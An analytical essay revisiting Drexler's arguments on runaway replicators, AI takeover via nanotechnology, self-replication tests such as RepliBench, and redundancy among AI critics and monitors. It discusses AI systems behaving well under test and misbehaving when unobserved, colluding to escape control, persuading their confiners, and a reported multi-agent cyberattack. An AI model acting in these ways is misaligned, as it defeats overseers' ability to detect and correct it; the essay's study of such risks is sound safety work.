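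Freitas considered heat the most restrictive limit. He assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in two kilograms of petrol. If the replicators warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would release heat more quickly, which would make them easier to detect.

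People often remember the 20-month figure, but it applies to replicators that stay cool enough to escape notice. Replicators that didn't need to hide could keep multiplying until water boiled. At that temperature, his figures give about 12 days for the last doubling and roughly 24 days for the whole period in which heat limits growth. Drexler's "matter of days" was too short, though a few weeks would not be much better.

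Peter McCluskey objected that destruction could spread ten times faster than the heat calculation suggested, because replicators could kill plants and animals without converting them into more replicators. He thought the limit should be set by the least energy needed to disable the living matter, which seems correct. Another critic, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that a search for warm spots could fail if someone scattered the seeds widely before they began to multiply.

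Freitas nevertheless thought that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario he examined early enough for people to respond. He also thought runaway replicators were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that could eat all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort. The second conclusion is firmer because it doesn't depend on the quality of monitoring.

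### The 2004 revision

Drexler came to much the same view of accidents. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its molecular machinery in fixed positions and rely on prepared chemicals and outside power. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* attributes the earlier emphasis on self-replication to the biological model in his 1981 article. Unlike cells, factory equipment doesn't have to copy itself, so long as the factory as a whole can produce more factories.

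Freitas and Merkle quote the center's list of what gray goo would need in one tiny package: a way to move, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a digestive system for random chemicals, and the machinery to build copies. A fabricator removed from a desktop factory would have only the machinery to build copies, and it would be inert without its power supply.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wrote that he had sketched it because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the dangers. If he could do it again, he would still describe the risks, but under a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also introduce the desktop factory sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and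 small rubber feet instead of a swarm.

After revising his view, Drexler still held that physical law permits runaway replication, but he now thought nobody had a reason to do the difficult engineering. He considered the chief danger to be what people would deliberately do with powerful technology while competing with one another. The center went further and claimed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point", which an argument about incentives can't establish. In the same passage, the center worried about irresponsible hobbyists, since people write and release computer viruses for very little reward.

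### Nanotechnology as a superintelligence's tool

By then writers on AI had also begun to use nanotechnology to explain how a machine with no body could come to control the physical world. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described an AI that learns to solve the protein folding problem and designs proteins that assemble into simple molecular machines. It emails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order, then pays somebody to mix the vials that arrive, or tricks them into doing it. The resulting machines take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and build better machines, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

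Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a week, or about 19,000 years of thinking at a millionfold speedup. He offered the plan only as the best he could think of, and supposed that a faster mind would find a better one.

Laboratory work and couriers take up nearly all of that week, so the plan has to work almost on the first try. Suppose the first machine needs twenty new proteins and each design has an even chance of working. All twenty would work about once in a million tries. The AI could order ten versions of each, but someone would have to find out which ones worked, and the person tricked into mixing the vials wouldn't have a testing laboratory. AI has since learned to predict the folds of many proteins, and nothing like that week has followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a far more general mind than AlphaFold, but it does show how much of the plan remains after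 the folding problem is solved.

Bostrom's takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) depends less on any single invention. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, the AI first improves itself, then plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly. Along the way it may acquire several "superpowers", abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Inventing technology and making money are two of them. Nanotechnology is an example of what the AI might use once it no longer has to hide.

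The fullest recent version of this argument is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It starts, as Drexler did, from living cells and the limits of evolution. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre across that can double in number in less than a day, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineered machines to do better. The supplement suggests that factories of the kind described in *Nanosystems* could double every hour, spread through the air and, on a timer, release botulinum toxin, which is lethal at a dose of a millionth of a gram.

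Freitas estimated that airborne replicators living on sunlight and air would black out the sky in under three days, and he treated this as the fastest possible rate. The supplement disputes his figures because his machines carried heavy radiation shielding that they might not need. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true limit could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days, a 240-fold range that is not much use for planning a defence.

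Yudkowsky had earlier described similar machines, "diamondoid bacteria", as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether the idea is a deadly threat or a dead end, with experimental advice from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. The machines would have to be made of the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen found in air. Freitas thought this possible in theory but very difficult. He compared three component designs, and these elements made up 91% of one by weight but less than 40% of each of the other two. The scenario is a strange choice for a lower bound because it needs new designs for most of the machines' parts.

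The case for AI risk doesn't depend on any of this being feasible. The supplement describes its guess about nanotechnology as not "critical to the argument", and the book's main takeover story doesn't use general-purpose atomic manufacturing, though tiny molecular machines do appear in chapter 9, where the story ends. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* presents that chapter as a best guess about technology near the physical limits. An AI could seek power through money, persuasion, computer attacks or engineered diseases, none of which requires an assembler.

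With nanotechnology, an AI could dispense with people much faster. Without it, a hostile AI would need ordinary mines, power stations and chip factories, and human workers to run most of them until robots could take over. The transition would probably take years and be hard to hide. Someone who thinks assemblers are impossible should therefore expect any takeover to be slower, easier to resist and probably somewhat less likely.

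If assemblers are possible, the AI scenarios also weaken Drexler's 2004 argument that nobody would bother to build a free-living replicator when a desktop factory is simpler and works better. That is true for a manufacturer with electricity and suppliers, but an AI with the goal of operating without human suppliers would have a good reason to prefer a replicator that runs on sunlight and air.

### Programs that copy themselves

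Software can replicate without nanotechnology. An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, which anyone with access can copy, but the copy does nothing until it runs on suitable chips. The supply of chips therefore limits replication, as the supply of chemicals does in Drexler's bottle. If each copy needed eight chips, twenty doublings would produce about a million copies and occupy more than eight million chips, most of which their owners would already be using.

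In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how close AI agents were to replicating themselves. It divided the job into obtaining money and computers, getting a copy of the model out of its developer's systems, installing it elsewhere, and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of them yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

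The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would get credit about half the time. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test environment, but outside it any of them might alert a bank or a security team.

In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests cover separate, simplified steps, but in a real escape an agent would have to complete them all in sequence. With one try and a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would succeed about 13% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. Testers also tell the model to attempt each step, so the tests measure whether it can replicate, not how often it would try to unprompted.

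## How could AI systems be made trustworthy?

Drexler argues in chapter 11 that people can build very reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Engineers add spare parts, have several teams design the same thing separately, and test the results. He applies this approach to bridges, computers and replicators, then to AI systems, where the spare parts can be whole minds that watch one another. The reliability of such a system depends on how often its parts fail together.

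### The bridge

Drexler asks readers to imagine a suspension bridge hung from cables that each have one chance in 365 of breaking on any day. The bridge needs five cables and has six. If workers replace broken cables daily, it falls only when two break on the same day, and he expects it to last about ten years. With ten cables, the expected life rises to more than ten million years, and with fifteen, to more than ten thousand times the age of the Earth.

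The web edition of the book includes a reader's objection to these sums. They seem to be wrong, though on the cautious side. Six cables form 15 pairs, so the chance that at least two break on a given day is about 15/365², or one in 8,900, which works out to about once every 24 years. Counting each pair twice, once for each order in which the cables could break, reproduces Drexler's figures. This only halves the answer for six cables. But a set of six cables can break in 720 orders and a set of eleven in almost 40 million, so his later figures are much too low.

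| Cables | Must break before the bridge falls | Drexler's figure | Recomputed, with daily repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | none | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 2 | about 10 years | 24 years | 134 days |
| 10 | 6 | over 10 million years | 31 billion years | 309 days |
| 15 | 11 | over 10,000 times the Earth's age | 7 trillion times the Earth's age | 451 days |

Spare cables help little without repair, since even fifteen last only about fifteen months if nobody replaces the broken ones. A fault in a program is harder to see than a snapped cable and may go unnoticed until it matters.

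The enormous lifetimes also require the cables to break independently. Suppose that about once a century a storm snaps all the cables together. The six-cable bridge would then last about 20 years and the other two about a century each, and a bridge with a thousand cables would last no longer than one with ten.

Drexler says that engineers who want reliable transport between two islands should build a second bridge, some distance from the first and to a different design, instead of just adding more cables to one bridge. They should then add a tunnel, a ferry and airports.

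He also proposes that replicators carry several copies of their instructions and compare them, so that random damage to one copy doesn't change what the machine builds. This is a good use of redundancy, because stray radiation is unlikely to damage the same instruction in every copy. But the comparison wouldn't catch an instruction that was bad from the start, because every copy would contain it.

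### Independent designs

Spare copies can't correct a mistake in the design, since every copy contains it. Drexler's remedy is design diversity, or running independently designed systems in parallel. For software, several programmers work separately from the same specification, and their programs vote on each answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says that cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made code cheap enough that people are trying it again.

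Programs are less obviously likely to fail independently than cables are. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that engineers generally accept that hardware failures from physical wear are independent, but can't assume the same of software. Drexler cites work on design diversity by John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles. They reported 21 related faults, which had already given some reason to doubt that software failures are independent.

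The best-known test, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, came out in January 1986, the year of Drexler's book. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate program that they had good reason to trust.

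Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

In Knight and Leveson's published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million tests. If failures were independent, two or more programs in a group of three would fail together about once in a million tests, so a majority vote would cut failures by a factor of more than 600. Averaged over every possible group of three, they actually failed together on about 37 tests, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19. That is a large improvement, but far smaller than independent failures would have given. Any of the six perfect programs would have done better alone than the average group of three, though nobody could have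 identified them from the 200 tests.

Some of the shared faults came from errors in reasoning that seem easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so keeping the teams apart had not been enough to prevent shared faults.

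The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They also thought the method could still reach a required reliability with more versions. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson complained that these critics had misdescribed their work.

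Testing can't easily settle how often two programs will fail together. A program that passes a million random tests could still have a failure rate of about three in a million, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that a pair fails together no more than once in a billion uses would take billions of tests. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required reliability is this high, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

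Engineers can also use two designs without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the flaps and slats on the wings. If the programs disagree by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. Swedish State Railways similarly turned its signals red when two programs disagreed.

An average pair of the students' programs failed together on 13 tests in a million, so such a rule would have caught at least 98% of an average program's failures. The pair would have stopped about 1,400 times in a million tests. That's a good trade when stopping is safe, as it often is when an AI system requests permission to build something.

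### Minds that check one another

Drexler follows Minsky in describing a mind as a society of simpler agencies, so he can apply the same principle inside a single AI system. Some parts could propose actions while others rejected them on ethical grounds, somewhat as a person's conscience does. He also draws on *The Scientific Community Metaphor* (1981), by William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, which models problem-solving programs on the way scientists work. Rival proposers put forward ideas and critics attack them, so a bad idea can fail even when its author is biased. Whole AI systems could check one another in the same way, and Drexler places a similar hope in active shields, his automated defences against dangerous replicators. He returned to competition among programs in his later Agora proposal for a market of software services.

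If each critic in an AI system's conscience can veto an action, one sound critic is enough to stop a harmful plan, whereas a vote would require a majority. Suppose a system has five critics and each catches 90% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful plan in 100,000 gets past all five. But if each critic also objects to 2% of harmless plans, together they will block almost 10% of them, which will tempt the owner to switch some of the critics off.

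The proposer must also be unable to change the critics. EURISKO's heuristics could alter any safeguard that Lenat put in the same code, and a critic that the rest of an AI system can edit would be no safer. Training can also compromise a critic, though less obviously. If trainers reward the whole system for finishing tasks, they also reward the critic for not objecting.

The comparison with science is less reassuring for ethics than for engineering. Chemists who disagree about a reaction can run it and see what happens, but two AI systems that disagree about whether a plan is morally right have no experiment to run. They can appeal only to people or to the standards their designers gave them. Science can also take decades to reject a mistake, which would be too slow for a machine that designs and builds things within minutes.

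Drexler adds in an endnote that not every AI system has to be trustworthy, as long as some are and can help people deal with the rest. This is a much easier goal than making every system safe.

Drexler's plan requires people to identify the trustworthy AI systems without relying on what those systems say about themselves. If a second system vouches for the first, people still need a way to tell whether the second is trustworthy. The trustworthy systems also have to be capable enough to understand what the others are doing. A simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly may be unable to follow the plans of a much more capable AI designer, while a system that can follow them may be just as hard to check as the designer. The plan is most plausible when the difference in ability is small, or for jobs in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

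Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide some evidence that a weaker system can help train a stronger one. They trained larger language models on the answers of smaller models that they had already tuned for the tasks. Across 15 language tasks, the smaller models scored 79.2% accuracy, while the larger ones scored 75.1% before this training and 82.5% after it. The larger models improved most where the two models had made different mistakes.

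That supports Drexler's idea that some systems can help improve others. However, the experiment was about sharing knowledge, and the larger models had no reason to resist the training or hide anything. An auditor has the harder job of catching a system that is trying to avoid detection.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies may be less independent than the designers Drexler wanted, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options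 at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy added more than 5 points. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

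Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so simple agreement makes good models look alike. The researchers therefore used

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive scores mean they agree more. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to each option and treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher scores, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

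Both studies may overstate how many real blind spots the models share. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the same tests would probably agree on some of them too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could be either more alike or less alike. Still, the pattern appeared in both studies, and Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of it.

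Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family, which had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions. It accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

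Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it would have gotten wrong.

The five critics in the earlier example would be much less effective if they shared blind spots. If one harmful plan in twenty exploits a mistake that all five would make, at least one in twenty gets through, instead of one in 100,000, and a sixth critic with the same blind spot would not catch those plans. A different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof, a physical test or a person who knows the subject, would be more useful. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software. Hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent them, instead of hoping that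 separate teams will happen to be different.

### A shared flaw in goals

Diversity would help if the machines had different bad goals. Suppose one machine's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to calculate digits of pi. Each needs resources that the other would use, so each has a reason to expose the other's plan. Three machines with unrelated bad goals are also unlikely to vote for the same harmful project.

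Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that even machines with very different final goals could all gain from escaping human control. They would then have a reason to work together until they escaped, although each would have to worry about what the others would do next. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together in a cyberattack on another company. Putting more agents in a system therefore doesn't guarantee that they will restrain one another.

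Unlike a cable, a machine could also choose when to fail, behaving well through a thousand tests and misbehaving only when it expected its critics to miss it. Engineers could then learn very little about the risk from the failure rate they had measured. Random spot checks and unannounced changes of critic would help, because the machine could not be sure when it was safe to misbehave.

If every machine has the same bad goal, adding more of them gives no protection. Copies of one model share the same flaws, like cables from one faulty batch. Models from different companies could also acquire the same flaw if their trainers all rewarded answers that merely looked good to raters. The critics would then approve harmful plans that looked good, and their agreement would give people false confidence.

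Knight and Leveson's experiment had a similar limit. All 27 programs started from the same specification, which the researchers had carefully corrected after an earlier study. If it had still contained an instruction to launch at the wrong objects, the programs could all have given the same wrong answers. The trusted program would have given them too if its author had worked from that instruction.

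Engineers can write more than one specification. Kelly and Avizienis used three, each in a different specification language, but the same person wrote them all, so a misunderstanding could have entered every version. For AI systems, separate groups would have to decide what the machines should do and must never do. Their instructions would sometimes conflict because the groups wanted different things, and the owners could not learn which group was right by comparing the machines.

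## Could dangerous machines be contained or countered?

Drexler concedes in chapter 11 that attackers would start with an advantage. A dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers also couldn't build the defence until they had assemblers, and by then somebody could build the replicator too. He therefore expects "a time of danger" after the assembler breakthrough, however well people prepare, and proposes ways to contain replicators while engineers work on the defence.

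### Replicators that cannot run wild

The simplest precaution is to keep replicators behind several walls or in a laboratory in space. Drexler thought this would be fairly easy, because simple replicators have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. Walls would probably contain them, but people could still carry them out. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* reports that in 2015 the US military's Dugway Proving Ground accidentally sent live anthrax spores to laboratories in eight states. The samples should have contained only inactivated spores.

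Drexler therefore wanted replicators that would be harmless even if they escaped. Engineers could give each one a counter, like those in cells, that stops it after a fixed number of replications. The limit would have to be low, since 20 doublings turn one replicator into a million and 40 turn it into a trillion. Engineers could also make replicators depend on artificial "vitamins" or on conditions found only in the laboratory.

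A copying error could remove either safeguard. A replicator with a broken counter would keep multiplying after the others had stopped, so selection would favour that error. Drexler proposed building replicators that cannot evolve. They would use their spare copies of the instructions to repair any damage, and shut down long before errors could accumulate. Their programs would also be brittle, since most programs fail when changed at random, as Lenat's early heuristics did.

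Brittleness protects well against a replicator acquiring a complicated new ability, such as digesting grass, which would take many changes at once. It protects less well against the loss of a safeguard, because one change is often enough to break it. Engineers would need to build the counter so that any damage to it stopped the whole machine.

Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. These safeguards deal mainly with accidents. Drexler considered theft and deliberate abuse a harder problem, because the opponents would be intelligent.

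### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

To reduce the temptation to steal assemblers, Drexler proposed giving people limited ones. A limited assembler makes only the products in its program, and it copies itself a fixed number of times or not at all. It might make houses, computers and toothbrushes but no weapons. Drexler expected that nobody could reprogram it without special tools that only assemblers could build.

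This lock is only as good as the computer security behind it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, treat secure computing as a precondition for their defences against advanced nanotechnology. They cite Stuxnet, which was among the most sophisticated computer viruses ever made. Once people worked out how it operated, much less skilled attackers could reuse it. Someone who unlocked a limited assembler could likewise publish the method, and the unlocked machine might be able to build the tools for unlocking others.

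Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that could build anything, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory for them, a computer accessory the size of a thumb. Its work space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. The user directs a molecular arm from a computer and watches the result on a screen. Layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a demolition charge surround the work space. If anything breaks through the sensors from either side, the charge vaporises the contents and the shell contains the blast.

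The laboratory lets out information but nothing solid, so people could safely test even voracious replicators inside it. After a public review, limited assemblers could build the useful designs for everyone.

However, the design of a voracious replicator is also information. The design is harmless while everyone outside has only limited assemblers, but Drexler calls his measures "delaying tactics" and expects other groups to develop unrestricted assemblers eventually. Those groups could then start with a collection of tested weapon designs.

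### Active shields

Drexler concluded that people would one day have to live among dangerous replicators that others had made. They would need active shields, nanomachines spread through the environment that would find and destroy these replicators as white blood cells destroy germs.

To shrink an outbreak, a shield has to destroy replicators faster than they multiply. If they double every seventeen minutes, it must destroy more than half of them in that time. It also has to find them first, ideally while the outbreak still weighs about a milligram.

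Drexler's main evidence that defence can succeed is that living things have fought off bacteria and viruses for ages. Defenders are on home ground, with stockpiles, allies and local knowledge. This shows that defence isn't hopeless, but immune systems often fail, and life has continued because the death of one animal leaves others alive. The Earth has only one biosphere, so if a shield protecting all of it failed once, there might be no chance to recover.

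Drexler proposed developing shields through contests, with EURISKO's war-game fleets as his model. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would pit replicators against shields inside sealed laboratories of various sizes. Promising shields would then undergo larger tests in Earthlike environments in space.

Such contests would expose many flaws cheaply, but they would also favour shields that suited the contest, much as EURISKO's fleets exploited the rules of Traveller. A chamber as wide as a hair would also lack the wind, soil and animals that a shield would meet outside. A real attacker could skip the contest, study the winning shield and design something to get past it.

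The shield itself could be dangerous. It would have to be nearly everywhere and destroy unfamiliar machines within minutes, usually before it could consult a person. If it mistook a useful machine or a living cell for a threat, the result would resemble an autoimmune disease. An essay published by Nanotechnology Now (2004) called Drexler's concept "seemingly suicidal". Its writer struggled to find an alternative, and described the one he eventually devised, a "superswarm", as insane in its own way.

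### A million years in one year

Drexler thought the defenders could overcome the attackers' advantage by thinking faster. Suppose the leading force, his term for whoever first develops assemblers, had automated engineers that worked a million times faster than people. If it used them for one year, he argued, it could build shields based on a million years of engineering. That might be enough to prepare for every threat that physics allows.

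A million years of work in one year is less overwhelming than it sounds, because a million engineers do the same amount. Drexler could reply that the leading force would run many machines at once, and that one mind working for a million years could develop an idea further than a million minds working for a year each.

Testing would be slower. In the smallest sealed laboratory, one replicator would need about 20 doublings, or five and a half hours, to become a million. If each contest ended then, engineers could run only about 1,600 in a row each year. Running millions at once would let them try a great many designs, but it wouldn't give them more chances to learn from one round before starting the next.

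The lead would also disappear quickly if attackers obtained the same AI. Someone who stole a copy and ran it for a month would get 83,000 years of engineering, and would have a simpler job than the defenders.

Above all, the plan needs trustworthy AI before it can start. The automated engineers would be designing machines that covered the planet and destroyed whatever they classified as a threat, which would give an AI system with harmful goals an exceptional opportunity to cause harm. People could not check all of the engineers' work. If checking took a hundredth of the time that designing did, one machine's output for a year would keep 10,000 people busy for a year. Other AI systems could help check it, but only if they did not share the same flaw.

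The million-year lead argument is about defending people from replicators, and it can't also cover untrustworthy AI, because such an AI might have designed the shield.

### Vinge's objection

People who could not trust the automated engineers might still try to confine them and use only their results. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attributed this idea to Drexler, citing *Engines of Creation*, and rejected it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls confinement "intrinsically impractical". The closest thing to physical confinement in chapter 11 of *Engines* is the sealed laboratory, which was meant for assemblers, so Vinge was applying the idea to machines that would be much harder to confine.

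Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the readers would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. If the masters spent ten seconds reading a message, the prisoner would have almost four months to prepare the next one. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman because it is merely fast, and he thought a mind of a better kind would be profoundly different.

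The sealed laboratory suits a replicator because a replicator is dangerous only as a physical object. But an AI can act through what it tells people, and the laboratory is built to let information out. If the AI persuades its user to build a device or connect a cable, the sensors detect no breach and the charge doesn't go off. Drexler describes the same weakness in his endnote about machines that might plot and scheme.

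Still, Vinge was too confident that the prisoner would get out. Thinking for longer doesn't reveal facts about the guards that the data connection never supplied. Vinge himself doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Guards can also restrict the machine's replies. If it can only answer yes or no, or only supply a mathematical proof that a simple program can check, it has little opportunity to persuade them. In the persuasion experiments, even limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies eliminated its lead over coached debaters.

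Strict confinement could make an untrusted AI fairly safe to consult on small questions. But the design of an active shield is far more complex than a yes-or-no answer, and the million-year lead depends on people building enormous, unfamiliar machines on the AI's advice.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. The strength of this argument depends on how much capability the rules take away. Customers may well prefer an automated engineer that cannot cheat them, even if it works a little more slowly, but a government at war may not.

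Confining one dangerous AI, even perfectly, would not contain any others. Peterson and colleagues expect knowledge of how to build such machines to spread quickly, and expect some people to build and release their own. Confinement would then only delay the danger from AI, as with replicators.

### Shields that watch one another

The Foresight Institute has developed the idea of the active shield further, citing the book as its source. Its writers warn that cheap technology may let a handful of people kill everyone, but that a world government strong enough to prevent this could itself destroy or enslave civilisation. They propose "multipolar" shields, owned by different parties, that would all monitor one another. If one shield misbehaved, the others together would be strong enough to stop it.

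These shields would need extraordinary surveillance. Satellites can spot much nuclear weapons work, but someone could make a molecular weapon in a small room, so the sensors might have to reach into homes. The institute proposes encrypting whatever the sensors record and releasing only what matches an agreed warning sign. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly reports explosives and reveals nothing else about the suitcase.

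If a billion desktop factories were each inspected once a day, even a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate would send robots after a thousand innocent people daily. The watchers would also find it hard to tell when one of them was leaking private data. Privacy protections have been abandoned before. ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency, would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause, but a more intrusive system without those protections eventually replaced it.

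Switching on the shields could start the war they were meant to prevent, because a country that saw a rival about to deploy one might attack first for fear of being left at the rival's mercy. The institute has no simple answer to this, and admits it greatly fears that "an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". For the same reason, Peterson and colleagues doubt that anyone will make good use of design-ahead. In the years when engineers could design a defence, each side could also design its weapons.

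Defenders have more hope in computer security, because engineers can sometimes remove the flaw an attacker needs. Peterson and colleagues describe seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood a full simulated attack. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers think it does. Most of the techniques for building secure systems date from the 1960s and 1970s, but companies have kept using insecure systems because replacing them would be so expensive, and more engineering wouldn't remove that obstacle.

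### Defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader case for favouring defence. Fortune (2023) describes his essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technology in general, especially the kinds that protect people without concentrating power.

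*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) restates this as a preference for defence over offence and a preference for tools that a small group can deploy over tools that need a large group. The two preferences can conflict, because equipment that lets a small clinic make its own vaccines might also help a small group make a virus.

Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), includes a story about a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when a device warns them, and the disease dies out. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so nothing has to seek out and destroy the virus. If each patient would otherwise infect three people and filters prevented half of those infections, masks and staying at home would need to prevent only a little over a third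 of the rest.

Defences like air filters also avoid the worst fear about active shields, because they can't be used to conquer anyone. But they wouldn't stop replicators that lived on plants or sunlight, because those don't need to pass from person to person.

Buterin wants protection that doesn't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Drexler asked readers to pretend, for the sake of argument, that the good guys were making policy for the leading force. Both men want to favour defence, but there is no sign that Buterin took this aim from Drexler. Buterin compares his outlook with that of Europe's Pirate Parties, John Stuart Mill and Stewart Brand.

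The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if powerful AI were fifty years away, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, defenders won't finish in time, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work down.

In reply, Buterin suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. The owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. People would do that work with most of the large computers switched off, whereas Drexler hoped to fit a million years of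 work into one year by running the fastest AI available.

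## Who should develop the technology, and could it be stopped?

In chapter 12, Drexler argues that nobody can safely stop work on AI and molecular nanotechnology. He wants the democracies to develop both first and use their lead to prepare defences. The leading force would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history, so his plan makes sense only if a halt is hopeless and that force can be trusted with the power.

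### The case against a halt

Drexler considers ways to stop the technology's development, from the smallest to the largest. He argues that a researcher who refuses to do dangerous work changes little, because others will do it. A country that bans the research drops out of the race. Popular movements can win such bans only where the people hold power, so a more repressive state would probably take the lead.

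Drexler contrasts this with giving up nuclear weapons. A disarmed country can still resist an invader, because the invader can't use nuclear bombs to govern a city. He thinks resistance would be useless against assemblers and advanced AI, which a state could use to rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis".

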